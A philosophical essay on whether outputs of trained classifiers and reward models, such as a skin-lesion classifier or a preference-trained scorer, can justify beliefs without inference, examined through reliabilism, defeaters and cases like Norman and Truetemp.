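# Whether the outputs of trained classifiers and reward models can justify beliefs without inference

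## Classifiers, reward models and justification without inference

One of the oldest questions in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, is whether every justified belief needs support from other beliefs. Many philosophers think that perception is an exception, so that someone who sees a lamp on the table can reasonably believe it is there without having any argument for it. The same question arises for machine-learning systems, which get their behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. When a program labels a photograph of a mole "malignant", or scores one answer above another, the output alone might make it reasonable to believe the result, roughly as seeing can. Or the belief might be reasonable only for someone who also has evidence that the program is accurate.

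### A mole and two answers

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new cases to categories, often with a probability. Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial classifier for skin lesions, is a typical example. Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* that its training set contained 100,021 images of benign lesions and 29,466 of malignant ones, all taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument with its own light.

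The program contains a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. In each round of training, it computes a score for an image, and a training procedure compares the score with the recorded label and shifts the settings slightly to move the score towards the label. After many rounds, the settings stay fixed. For a photograph of a new mole, Moleanalyzer pro returns a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as malignant.

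People already act on such outputs without a specialist checking them. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that evaluates medical technology for the National Health Service, lets clinics use a similar classifier, DERM, for three years while more evidence is collected. When DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway and receives the result with safety advice. A dermatologist reviews the case if the label is cancer or pre-cancer. NICE also wants a professional to review cases in people with black or brown skin, because most of the evidence comes from people with white skin. Otherwise, a patient can come to believe that a mole is harmless although no dermatologist has looked at the picture. Lay members of NICE's committee worried that some patients would not trust such a result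 and would go back to their family doctor. A fair way to put the philosophical question is to ask whether those patients would be unreasonable.

A reward model is trained, usually on human comparisons, to score an AI system's answers or actions. Developers mostly use the scores to train language models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on building a family of reasoning models, describes one such reward model. Its developers took an existing language model and added a final layer that outputs a single number. They trained it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people had preferred, to give the preferred response a higher score. Given answers A and B to a new question, the model scores each one. If A's score is higher, it is natural to believe that A is the better answer.

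A single score from a reward model of this kind means little by itself, because the model learns scores whose differences predict which response people will prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that such a score is not necessarily a calibrated probability that an answer is correct, meaning one that matches how often such answers are correct.

A system's training target is what it is adjusted to reproduce. For Moleanalyzer pro the target is the recorded labels, and for a reward model it is usually the raters' preferences. The target can differ from what people want to know. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. The best model's predictions matched the scientist's preference about 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. That figure measures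 agreement with scientists, not how many of the preferred hypotheses were true. Someone who sees hypothesis A scored above hypothesis B might believe that scientists would prefer A, or that A is more likely to be true, and these beliefs need different support.

### Having a reason and relying on it

Justification makes a belief reasonable to hold. James Pryor, in *Is There Non-Inferential Justification?*, uses the word broadly, so that a person has justification to believe something when believing it would be appropriate for them, given how likely it is to be true from their position. A justified belief can be false. In Vollmer and colleagues' test, Moleanalyzer pro labelled 48 of 155 benign lesions malignant, and a doctor who believed one of those labels may still have been reasonable.

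A person can have a good reason for a belief without basing the belief on it. Suppose a doctor knows that an accurate program has labelled a mole malignant, but believes the mole is malignant only because the patient has an unlucky birthday. The doctor has what philosophers call propositional justification, which is a good reason for the belief, but lacks doxastic justification, which also requires basing the belief on that reason.

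Inferential justification is the justification a belief gets from other justified beliefs that support it. Malmgren (2018), in *Varieties of Inference?*, sets out the standard account, on which the supporting propositions must together form a good argument and the believer must already have justification for each of them. In the mole example, the argument might be that the program labelled this lesion malignant, that lesions it labels malignant usually are, and that this one therefore probably is. Non-inferential justification, also called immediate or basic justification, does not come from other beliefs.

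Philosophers disagree about how much an inference demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* discusses a principle with two conditions. To be justified in believing one thing on the basis of another, a person must be justified in believing the evidence and in believing that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. The second condition draws its appeal from cases like palm-reading, where someone predicts an early death from a short line on a palm. Even if palm lines did track length of life, a person with no reason to think so would seem unjustified in the prediction. Critics reply that the condition confuses being justified with showing that one is justified. On their view, the prediction can be justified without a justified belief about the connection, which a person needs only to show that the prediction is justified. Much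 of the disagreement about outputs takes the same form, with a program's label in place of the palm line.

### The regress argument

The traditional argument that some justification is non-inferential is the regress argument. A doctor might believe that a mole is malignant because a program labelled it malignant and the program's labels are usually right. The belief that the labels are usually right also needs justification, which may come from a published trial. Trusting the trial requires a belief about how the researchers checked the diagnoses, and that belief needs support too. The chain might go on forever, but no finite person can complete an infinite series of inferences. It might loop back, but then a belief would help to support itself. Or it might stop at an unjustified belief, which cannot justify other beliefs. The conclusion is that if anyone is justified in believing anything,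 some beliefs must have justification that does not come from other beliefs. Foundationalism is the view that all other justified beliefs ultimately rest on beliefs of this kind.

Coherentists and infinitists reject this. Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another as parts of a web rather than in a chain. Infinitists, who include Peter Klein and a few others, accept the endless chain but deny that it undermines justification, since a person can have reasons available without having gone through them.

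Even if the regress argument works, it supports only beliefs that are basic in the weaker of two senses distinguished in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005). In the weaker sense, a basic belief does not owe its justification to any other belief the person holds. In the stricter sense, its justification does not depend on the person's having justification for any further proposition, believed or not. Suppose a patient believes a "benign" result without holding any opinion about the program's accuracy, but has justification for thinking it accurate, perhaps from years of good experience with the clinic. If the belief is justified only because of that background, it may be basic in the weaker sense but is not basic in the stricter one. The stricter sense is the one that matters for outputs, because hardly anyone thinks people must rehearse the accuracy figures each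 time.

The regress argument also does not identify which beliefs are basic. Philosophers mostly use examples to decide that. Pryor thinks examples also make a better case for immediate justification than the regress argument does, since a person who believes that they have a headache does not seem to need any further proposition in support. Someone can accept all of this, count beliefs about headaches and visible lamps as basic, and still insist that belief in a program's label needs evidence about the program.

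### Defeaters

Non-inferential justification can be defeated. A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates undercutting defeaters with a factory visitor who sees widgets that look red and then learns from the superintendent that red lamps are shining on them. The visitor loses the reason for thinking the widgets are red but gains no reason to think they are another colour. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false, such as a biopsy that finds no cancer in a mole the program had labelled malignant.

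Information about an input can weaken the support for one of a classifier's outputs but not another. Vollmer and colleagues gave Moleanalyzer pro two pictures of each of 350 lesions, one taken through a dermatoscope and one ordinary close-up. On the dermatoscope pictures, 107 of its 130 "benign" labels were right (82 per cent), compared with 123 of 200 on the close-ups (62 per cent). The accuracy of its "malignant" labels hardly changed, with 172 of 220 right on the dermatoscope pictures (78 per cent) and 118 of 150 on the close-ups (79 per cent). So for someone who knows these results, learning that the picture was an ordinary close-up undercuts a belief that the mole is benign but hardly affects the support for a belief that it is malignant, at least for a mix of lesions like the one in the test.

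A person who never learns what kind of picture it was has no defeater in this sense. Some philosophers also count unknown facts as defeaters, but they take such facts to prevent the belief from being knowledge, though it may still be justified.

Beliefs based on a program's output are not inferential merely because evidence against the program could defeat them. That their justification can be lost in this way does not show that it rested on evidence in the program's favour. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, makes the same point about perception. On Pryor's account, an experience of a lamp justifies the belief that there is a lamp unless something defeats it, and a person does not first need grounds for ruling out hallucination. This leaves open whether a program's output could justify beliefs in the same way.

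### Quick beliefs that still rest on something

Whether someone consciously reasons from the output to the conclusion is a psychological question, distinct from whether the justification for the conclusion depends on other beliefs, or on justification for them. In Pryor's example, a driver glances at the fuel gauge, sees that it reads "E", and at once believes that the car is out of petrol. The driver need not go through any steps of reasoning, yet the justification seems to rest on justification for believing that the gauge reads "E", together with background knowledge about cars and gauges. Pryor contrasts this with seeing a light ahead and believing that there is a light ahead, where the experience seems to be enough to justify the belief.

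A label on a screen is much like a needle on a gauge, and this similarity is probably the most natural reason to think beliefs about outputs are always inferential, however quickly they form. But this is an appeal to intuition, and not everyone will accept it. Alvin Goldman holds that a belief is justified when the process that produces it tends to produce true beliefs, and someone who agrees with him will ask why a reliable habit of reading gauges also needs background knowledge.

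Malmgren describes a rough test for whether a person's justification for one belief depends on their justification for a supporting belief. The test is whether losing the justification for the supporting belief, with everything else unchanged, would also remove the justification for the conclusion, but not the other way around. A doctor who lost every reason to connect the word on the screen with the state of the mole would seem to lose the justification for believing that the mole is malignant. Malmgren stresses that the test is fallible, because a belief can require things that do not support it. For example, nobody can believe that a mole is malignant without some grasp of what malignancy is, and a person may need other beliefs to have that grasp, but those beliefs are not evidence about this mole.

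Some cases cannot be classed as either inferential or non-inferential justification. Malmgren imagines Peggy, whose assistant describes a bird in flight, including its crown stripe and wingspan. Peggy immediately judges that it was a goat-eating nutcracker but cannot say how she reached that judgment. Her belief depends on the description, which suggests inference, but it is hard to find the remaining premises of a good argument among her justified beliefs. Malmgren concludes that a strict two-way division, as philosophers usually draw it, cannot be right. A doctor who has worked with the same classifier for ten years might well be in Peggy's position.

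### Internalism and externalism

Internalism is the view that justification depends only on the believer's mental states, or only on what the believer can find out by reflection. Its best-known support is a thought experiment in which a machine gives a brain in a vat exactly the same experiences as an ordinary person. Many people judge that the brain's beliefs would be as justified as the person's, even though nearly all its beliefs about its surroundings would be false.

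Externalists hold that justification can depend on facts the believer has no access to, such as how reliable a process actually is. They want justification to make a belief likely to be true in the way knowledge requires, and the beliefs of a brain in a vat are not likely to be true in that way.

Suppose two doctors with the same training and the same memories of past cases look at identical screens at different hospitals. One hospital's program works as it did in trials, but a faulty update broke the other's last night and nobody has noticed. An internalist will say the doctors are equally justified in believing what they read, while an externalist can say that only the doctor with the working program is justified.

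Internalists and externalists can both accept non-inferential justification. Pryor, an internalist, accepts it and thinks perceptual experience would justify beliefs no matter how unreliable it was. Externalists often accept it because some believers cannot reflect on their own reliability. William Alston argued in 1983 that a being too unsophisticated to offer any reasons could still know by perception that there is a tree in front of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* reports the same thought about small children and animals as a main motive for theories of entitlement. Entitlement is a default right to rely on a source without first having evidence that it is reliable.

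### Three believers

The question depends on who holds the belief. The simplest case is a person reading an output, such as a patient whose letter reports a benign mole or a developer who sees answer A scored above answer B. The output is plainly separate from the belief, since the person sees a word or a number and then believes something about the mole or the answer. The person could also, in principle, look up how the system performed in tests.

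A dermatologist may instead have looked at thousands of moles and learned what each biopsy found. After enough of this feedback, a new mole may simply look malignant. This training resembles the classifier's, but the dermatologist doesn't read a result from a screen. Pryor allows that training can change what a person's experience presents, so the comparison with seeing a light ahead may fit the dermatologist better than it fits the patient with the letter.

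The remaining believer is an AI system that acts on its own internal classifier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that developers use reward models to select among outputs as well as to train on them. A system could draft several answers, score each with a built-in component and send the one with the highest score. One part of the system passes the score to another, and the system may have no information about how accurate the scoring component is. Whether such a system believes anything is disputed. If the state that leads it to send answer A does count as a belief that A is better, the question is whether the score alone could justify that belief.

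## The reliabilist case for believing an output directly

According to process reliabilism, the best-developed externalist view, whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that formed it is. If that is right, a patient who reads "malignant" on an accurate app and believes it may be justified without any evidence about the app. Whether the theory has this consequence depends on how the patient gets from reading the output to believing it, and on whether the app's workings count as part of the process.

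### Goldman's two clauses

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman wanted to explain justification without terms such as "evidence" or "good reason", which need explaining as much as "justified" does. Almost everyone considers perception, memory and careful reasoning good ways to form beliefs, and wishful thinking and guesswork bad ones. The good ways mostly lead to truth, while the bad ways often lead to error. Goldman concluded that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the processes that cause or sustain it. A reliable process can err, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability because the ordinary notion of justification has none, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the minimum well above 50 per cent.

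Reasoning needs separate treatment. Someone who reasons well from false premises will often reach a false conclusion, and the reasoning is not to blame. Goldman therefore calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of the beliefs it produces are true when the beliefs it starts from are true. The theory then has two main clauses:

- If a belief results from a process that takes no beliefs as input (a belief-independent process), the belief is justified if the process is reliable.
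- If a belief results from a process that takes other beliefs as input (a belief-dependent process), the belief is justified if the process is at least conditionally reliable and the input beliefs are themselves justified.

An example from *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) helps explain why the input beliefs must be justified. Ken believes various absurdities, such as that the moon is made of cheese and that techno is the highest form of art, and he infers that all of them are true. Joining beliefs with "and" never leads from truths to a falsehood, but Ken's conclusion is as absurd as the beliefs he started with.

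Neither clause requires the believer to know, or even have an opinion about, whether the process is reliable. Goldman counted this as an advantage, since it allows young children and animals to have justified beliefs. The same feature makes the theory attractive to anyone who hopes that an output can justify a belief directly.

### The thermometer

A few years earlier, David Armstrong had compared non-inferential knowledge with the reading on a thermometer. Laws of nature connect a working thermometer's reading with the temperature of the room, and this connection doesn't depend on evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, Armstrong held that a non-inferential belief is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth through laws of nature. In a passage from his 1973 book, reproduced on the web page *David M. Armstrong* (2012), he argues that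 theories of this kind stop the regress of reasons, because the last belief in the chain can be knowledge through its connection to the world, without a further reason behind it.

Armstrong thought that a fact could cause someone to believe it without giving them knowledge of it. He imagined someone in a deranged state in which almost any strong stimulus makes them believe that a certain sound is nearby. If the stimulus happens to be that sound, it causes a true belief, but the person doesn't know that the sound is there. A mole program that labelled almost every dark spot malignant could fail in the same way. A melanoma could cause the label "malignant", but the label would be only a weak sign of melanoma.

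In Armstrong's comparison, the belief itself is the thermometer reading, not something the believer concludes from looking at a thermometer. The comparison therefore fits a dermatologist to whom a mole simply looks malignant, or an AI system that acts on its own internal classifier, better than it fits a patient with an app. For the patient, either the connection between the mole and the label or the connection between the label and the belief can fail.

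Armstrong's condition is also very strict, as one would expect of a condition on knowledge. Moleanalyzer pro's "malignant" labels were sometimes wrong even on dermatoscope pictures, so such a label does not guarantee that a lesion is malignant. Goldman's theory tolerates errors, so it is more promising for classifiers.

### Three patients who read "malignant"

Suppose Rosa, Idris and Mei each photograph a mole with the same app, and each sees the word "malignant". Assume the app's "malignant" labels are right 78 per cent of the time, as Moleanalyzer pro's were on those pictures, and that this is reliable enough.

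Rosa first believes that the screen reads "malignant". This belief is justified because it comes from perception, a belief-independent process, and people are very good at reading single words. Out of habit, and with no opinion about the app's accuracy, she then believes that the mole is malignant. This step starts from a belief, so the belief-dependent clause applies. Its input is justified, and its conditional reliability is the proportion of moles that are malignant when the screen reads "malignant", which is 78 per cent. Rosa's belief about the mole is therefore justified. It is inferential in a thin sense, because it gets some of its justification from her belief about the screen, but it does not rest on any evidence about the app.

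Idris also believes that the screen reads "malignant", but he infers that the mole is malignant from this and his belief that the app is usually right. The reasoning is fine, since the conclusion will usually be true if both beliefs are. But his belief about the app is an input, and the clause requires it to be justified. His belief about the mole is therefore justified if he got his belief about the app from a published trial, but probably not if he got it from a celebrity's advertisement, even though he is using the same app as Rosa.

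Mei has used the app so often that she no longer forms a belief about the word it displays. When she sees the word, she immediately believes that the mole is malignant, much as a fluent reader understands a sentence without thinking about its letters. This process takes no beliefs as input, so the belief-independent clause applies and her justification is fully non-inferential.

So whether a label can justify a belief without evidence of accuracy depends on whether a belief about accuracy is one of the inputs. Oddly, if Idris trusted the advertisement, Rosa's belief is justified and his isn't, even though he has at least considered the app's accuracy and she hasn't. Goldman offers a partial remedy: a belief can have several causal histories, and only one of them needs to be adequate to justify it. If Idris also relied on habit, his belief is justified after all, but if he relied only on the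 advertisement, it isn't. A reliabilist can reply that Idris reasoned badly and Rosa did not, but many people will feel that this is too lenient toward Rosa.

Whether most people resemble Rosa, Mei or Idris is a psychological question, but Idris's case is probably more common than Rosa's or Mei's, at least among first-time users. Most adults who trust a result from a clinic probably do so partly because they think clinics don't hand out useless apps. That belief helps to sustain their trust, and Goldman counts whatever sustains a belief among its causes. This is hard to confirm. The obvious test is whether people stop believing the result when they learn that the app is poor, but Rosa would presumably stop too. A better test would have to remove the background belief without introducing a doubt.

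Goldman's paper also contains a case that should worry anyone who wants to defend Rosa. Suppose that someone believes whatever the Pope asserts, and that the Pope is infallible. The process is perfectly reliable, but Goldman thinks we would not regard the resulting beliefs as justified. The suggested remedy is to count only processes that can take inputs with any content, which excludes one that works only on beliefs about what the Pope asserts. Rosa's habit works only on beliefs about what one app displays, so the remedy seems to exclude it too. The process to assess would have to be something broader, such as believing what medical devices display, and that may lead to truth more or less often than believing this app. (How broadly to describe a process is known as the generality problem.)

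Goldman added a condition to deal with people who ignore evidence against a reliable process. In his example, Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that almost all his memories of being seven are mistaken, but he goes on believing the memories. They are reliable, yet his beliefs do not seem justified. The condition is that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led them to drop the belief. A doctor who has read Vollmer and colleagues' results, and who knows that a picture is an ordinary close-up, could put the two together and doubt the label "benign". A doctor who fails to do so violates the condition. But Goldman meant thinking through evidence a person already has, not gathering more, so Rosa does not have to look up the app's accuracy. Critics doubt that the condition goes far enough, and their best-known examples are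 Norman and Truetemp, imaginary people with reliable sources of belief that they have no reason to trust.

### Where the process ends

The process that produces Rosa's belief might start at her eyes, or at the mole and run through the app. Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only events inside the believer's nervous system, because he thought justification concerns how well people deal with the information that reaches them. On this view, the app is part of Rosa's surroundings. Its accuracy still matters, because the reliability of a habit depends on where the person uses it. Beddor points out that even vision would be unreliable in a world full of mirages.

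Where the process begins matters most when a program fails without warning. Consider again the two doctors with identical screens, one of whom relies on a program that a faulty update broke last night. If the process starts at the eyes, both doctors use the same habit of believing such screens. One program's failure hardly changes how often that habit produces true beliefs, so both doctors can be justified. If the process includes the program, the doctors use different processes, and only one is reliable. A process reliabilist could therefore accept either verdict.

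Sanford Goldberg argues that when a hearer believes what a speaker says, the speaker's thinking is part of the process that produced the hearer's belief. Michaelian (2014), in *JFGI*, sets out the argument, which begins with memory. If someone formed a belief carelessly ten years ago and now remembers it perfectly, the belief is still unjustified, so assessing it means looking at the original process. Testimony looks similar, because however well a hearer listens, the resulting belief depends on how well the speaker perceived and thought.

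Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, denies that this applies to a mere mechanism such as a clock. As Michaelian reports the reasoning, a speaker, unlike a clock, can be rational or irrational, responsible or careless. Without some limit, every cause of a belief would become part of the process, and Goldberg limits the process to those who can meet or violate such standards.

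Michaelian rejects both steps. We do evaluate instruments, even if only for reliability, and judging them on fewer qualities still counts as evaluating them. In any case, the extent of a process should depend on how the process works, not on how we are prepared to judge its parts. One alternative is to include things that process information and exclude things that merely carry it. A device that calculates a tree's age would then be part of the process, but the tree's rings would not.

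Michaelian also compares two people who have been indoors all day. One asks somebody who has just come in and hears that it is about 35°C outside, and the other reads the same figure off a thermometer through the window. Intuitively, each belief is only as good as its source. This is persuasive, but it does not settle whether the belief-forming process includes the source, because an unreliable thermometer would also make the belief somewhat worse if it were only part of the surroundings. Michaelian concludes only that if the process extends to speakers, it should extend to instruments as well.

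These two criteria give different results for a trained network. Moleanalyzer pro turns a picture into a score by a long calculation, so it processes information and belongs inside the process on Michaelian's suggestion. On Goldberg's criterion it belongs with the clock, because it cannot be careless or irresponsible. The people who labelled its training images can be both, but none of them judged Rosa's mole, so they are not speakers telling her about it. A language model that offers reasons and revises its answer when someone objects is harder to place. It at least behaves as though it responds to reasons, but it is debatable whether that makes it answerable to the standards that apply to a speaker.

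The boundary of the believer is much less of a problem for an AI system that acts on a built-in scoring component. If the system is a believer at all, the component is already inside it. If the score is not itself a belief, the belief-independent clause applies, and the system needs no information about how accurate its scores are. Reliabilism therefore supports non-inferential justification more clearly here than it does for a person with an app, but only if the scores actually track which answers are better.

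### Durán's reliability indicators

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) develops a version of reliabilism for algorithms, called computational reliabilism. Its main rival is the view that people can justify believing an output by making the system transparent, that is, by showing how it got from input to output. For example, a program called LIME can show that sneezing and headache counted towards another program's prediction that a patient has flu, and that a lack of fatigue counted against it.

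Durán's case against transparency uses a classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The classifier scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups, where guessing would score 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán thinks that the classifier's label doesn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, and that looking inside the network would not help. It would reveal the calculations that produced the label, and using those calculations to justify the label would be circular.

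This is a good argument against treating transparency as the source of justification, but inspecting a network can still provide a defeater. Someone who learns that a label was based on the curve of a mouth has an excellent reason to distrust it. Durán acknowledges in a note that this sort of explanation could reveal that the network ignores what matters scientifically.

The face classifier is awkward for reliabilists too, since it looks accurate. Durán's main reply is that accuracy is not enough. On the chapter's definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of what Durán calls reliability indicators. Another reply is that the classifier could be accurate on one collection of photographs without tending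 to be right about people in general, and Durán wonders whether the result would hold for a larger and more varied set.

These indicators are of three types. Some concern technical performance, such as checking predictions about a disease against the records of earlier patients, or using methods that have worked well before. Others concern the program's links to established science and expert knowledge. BenevolentAI's system, which picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19, drew on known relations between genes, diseases and drugs, whereas Wu and Zhang's classifier drew on nothing from the study of crime. The rest are social, such as debate and replication. After the baricitinib result, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the team largely accepted the concern. Durán does not think any one indicator guarantees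 reliability, or that reliability in one place carries over to another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors.

It is unclear whether the indicators are supposed to make a belief justified or only to show that it is. Suppose a hospital team produced a mole program and did everything on Durán's list, while a hobbyist hit on a program with exactly the same settings by extraordinary luck and never tested it. The two programs give the same label to every photograph, so under the same conditions they are right equally often. Goldman's clauses give no obvious reason to treat their users differently, but on Durán's definition, read literally, only the hospital's patients can be justified. This is strange for a reliabilist, because the hobbyist's program is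 no more likely to be wrong.

It seems better to say that a program's reliability justifies belief in its output, and that testing and expert advice are good evidence of that reliability because they usually explain it. A body such as NICE needs that evidence to decide whether to recommend the program to clinics. On a reliabilist view, patients can justifiably believe the output without it, just as people who see well can justifiably believe what they see without having read about the eye.

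Durán sometimes seems to want more than this, and writes that we have justification by identifying the methods and expertise behind an algorithm. If the believer has to identify them, then a belief about the program's reliability becomes an input, the patient is in Idris's position, and the justification is inferential. Computational reliabilism would then be a useful account of which evidence to look for, close to Jumbly Grindrod's view that belief in an output rests on evidence about the instrument.

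### Reliability and high stakes

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that a reliable system can justify belief in its outputs even if nobody can explain how it works. They compare a network that has learned to identify birds with an expert bird-watcher who recognises a flycatcher but cannot say exactly how. The comparison leaves out a step, because the bird-watcher forms a belief in recognising the bird, whereas somebody else still has to believe the network's label. They also suggest that reliabilism may be the only way to justify belief in such outputs at present. That goes too far, since Idris can reason from a published trial without knowing how the app works inside.

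Smart and colleagues object that reliability does not provide the moral justification that some uses need. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a prisoner is to be rearrested. Officials use the score in deciding whether to release the prisoner. Smart and colleagues argue that such a decision must be open to challenge and that someone must be answerable for it. A prisoner cannot argue with the program or tell it about extenuating circumstances, however accurate it is. They recommend that institutions using such systems also have human procedures for appeal and accountability.

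These requirements apply to what officials do with the score, so they don't count against the claim that a reliable output can justify a belief. A judge could be justified in believing that a prisoner will probably be rearrested and still wrong the prisoner by refusing release without a hearing. The claim that high stakes also raise the standard for justified belief would need a separate argument, and a higher standard might only require a more reliable program.

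Being able to challenge an output still has some epistemic value. If the judge learns at a hearing that the prisoner has since had a disabling stroke, which the program could not take into account, the judge has a defeater for the belief that the score supported. Goldman's condition on evidence that a person already has lets reliabilists accept this. Without the hearing, the judge might never have learned of the stroke, and on Goldman's theory the belief could have stayed justified.

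## Reliable processes that the believer has no reason to trust

On Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input, unless something already available to the believer counts against it. The examples of Norman and Truetemp, two imaginary people with strange powers, have persuaded most epistemologists, including several leading reliabilists, that these conditions are too weak. An accurate classifier can replace the powers in these examples, so any repair to the theory also affects what a classifier's output can justify.

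### Norman, Truetemp and a chip

Laurence BonJour published the case of Norman in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance or his having the power himself. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City. He has no evidence about that either, but the belief is true, and his clairvoyance produced it. BonJour thinks Norman is irrational to hold it. From Norman's own point of view, the belief is true by accident, though someone who knew about his power could sensibly rely on him.

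Graham (2014), in *Against Inferential Reliabilism*, removes anything else that might support Norman's belief. In this version, Norman is four years old and got his power from a random mutation or a neurosurgeon's prank. His beliefs about the President arrive without any sensation or any feeling that they are true. He never acts on them and never finds out they were right. If someone asks how he knows, he may say his uncle must have told him. The belief still seems unjustified, even though the process that produced it is extremely reliable.

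Keith Lehrer describes the case of Truetemp in a 1990 book. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in Truetemp's head, a very accurate thermometer joined to a computer that can produce thoughts. Truetemp then thinks that it is 104 degrees outside, and he accepts the thought without checking it or wondering where it came from. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea that such thoughts of his are nearly always right. Lehrer's conclusion is about knowledge, but most later writers also use the case against reliabilist theories of justification. The case is also a difficulty for Armstrong's comparison between non-inferential knowledge and a thermometer reading, since Truetemp works much like a thermometer and yet, according to Lehrer, doesn't know the temperature.

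The example works equally well with a mole classifier. Suppose that, during an unrelated operation, surgeons implant a chip in Hanna that takes signals from her optic nerve and runs a program as accurate as Rosa's app. When the program's score for a mole passes 0.5, the chip makes Hanna believe that the mole is malignant. She sees no word and feels nothing unusual. The next morning she glances at a neighbour's arm and believes that he has skin cancer.

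The chip takes no beliefs as input, so Goldman's theory seems to imply that Hanna's belief is justified. This implication is clearer than in Rosa's case because the chip is inside Hanna's head, so there is no question whether a distant program is part of the process. Yet Hanna seems unjustified in believing this about her neighbour.

A reliabilist could reply that Hanna knows untrained people can't diagnose cancer at a glance, so Goldman's condition about evidence she already has rules her belief out. This is a good reply for an adult, but it fails for a four-year-old with the same chip, who knows nothing about diagnosis and whose belief seems no better than Hanna's. These beliefs therefore appear to lack justification from the start, rather than having justification that is then defeated.

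Reliabilists could also insist that Norman and Hanna are justified and that the contrary intuition is mistaken. Lyons points out in *Goldman on Evidence and Reliability* that Goldman never gave this reply. Lyons doesn't give it either, although he is a convinced reliabilist.

### Sarah's unconscious arithmetic

Lyons's repair starts from the observation that some beliefs need support from other beliefs, such as the belief that a certain party will win the next election, that dopamine is released in a particular part of the brain, or that the hen in front of someone has 42 speckles. If one of these beliefs simply appeared in an ordinary person's head, and did not come from memory, the person would not be justified in holding it, however reliable the process that produced it.

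His main example is about Sacagawea, who travelled with the explorers Lewis and Clark. Sarah knows that Sacagawea joined the expedition in November 1804 and had a six-month-old baby in August 1805. Most people could work out from this that Sacagawea was pregnant when she joined, because the baby must have been born in about February 1805 and pregnancy lasts about nine months. Sarah's brain goes through the same steps without her being aware of them. She has no beliefs about when the baby was born, how long a pregnancy lasts or even how many months there are in a year. Surgeons installed the reasoning last night without telling her, and before that she would have concluded nothing from the same two facts.

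Sarah starts from justified beliefs and reasons in a conditionally reliable way, so she satisfies Goldman's clause for belief-dependent processes, but Lyons thinks she is plainly unjustified. In another version, Sarah can't consciously read, and merely seeing the printed sentences triggers the calculation. That process takes no beliefs as input, so it satisfies his clause for belief-independent processes, but Sarah still seems unjustified.

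Sarah resembles a classifier more closely than Norman does, because the way she gets her answer isn't mysterious. Something in her head does a sound calculation that she can't follow. If Lyons is right about her, the soundness of a hidden calculation is not enough to justify a person in believing its result.

Lyons tests whether Sarah and Truetemp lack only a conscious sign of what is going on. In his version of the case, Truetemp hears an odd sound in his head whose pitch rises and falls with the temperature, and the sound feeds into the reliable process. Truetemp's belief about the temperature still seems just as unjustified. It would be justified if he had good reason to believe that the pitch followed the temperature. Lyons concludes that Truetemp is missing a belief, and that no extra experience would make up for it.

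Someone who had never heard of programs that classify moles and saw "0.83" beside a photograph would be in much the same position as Truetemp with his sound. The word "malignant" seems better than a bare number, but much of the difference surely comes from what readers already believe about clinics, apps and the sort of person who would put such a word on a screen.

### Which systems can produce basic beliefs

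If some beliefs need supporting beliefs and others don't, a reliabilist has to say which are which. Lyons (2009) argues in the book *Perception and Basic Beliefs* that the answer depends on the cognitive system that produced the belief, and not on anything the believer could notice by introspection. Lyons sets out the details more briefly in *Precis of perception and basic beliefs* (2010). A "primal" system is one that meets two conditions:

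- None of the intermediate steps between its input and its output are conscious beliefs.
- It developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints.

A belief is basic if a primal system produced it without basing it on other beliefs. A basic belief is justified if it was reliably produced and nothing defeats it. To be justified, any other belief must come from a reliable inference from justified beliefs.

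Norman, Truetemp and Hanna all have systems that meet the first condition and fail the second, because their abilities appeared overnight. Lyons contrasts them with Nyrmoon, who belongs to an alien species for whom clairvoyance is a normal sense. Nyrmoon's clairvoyance matured as he grew up, much as human sight does, and he learned to pick out objects with it. Most people find it much easier to accept that Nyrmoon's beliefs are justified. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* reports that Goldman came to a similar view about a species that detects its surroundings by "clairvoyance waves".

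Learning also affects how specific a basic belief can be. An ordinary person can have the basic belief that there is a table in the room, but not that it is an 1851 Chippendale. The limit differs from person to person, and Lyons thinks two people with identical experiences can be justified in different beliefs because they have learned different things. So a dermatologist who has seen thousands of moles might have the basic belief that this one is malignant. Hanna could not have that basic belief, even if she looked at the same mole and her chip was more accurate than the dermatologist.

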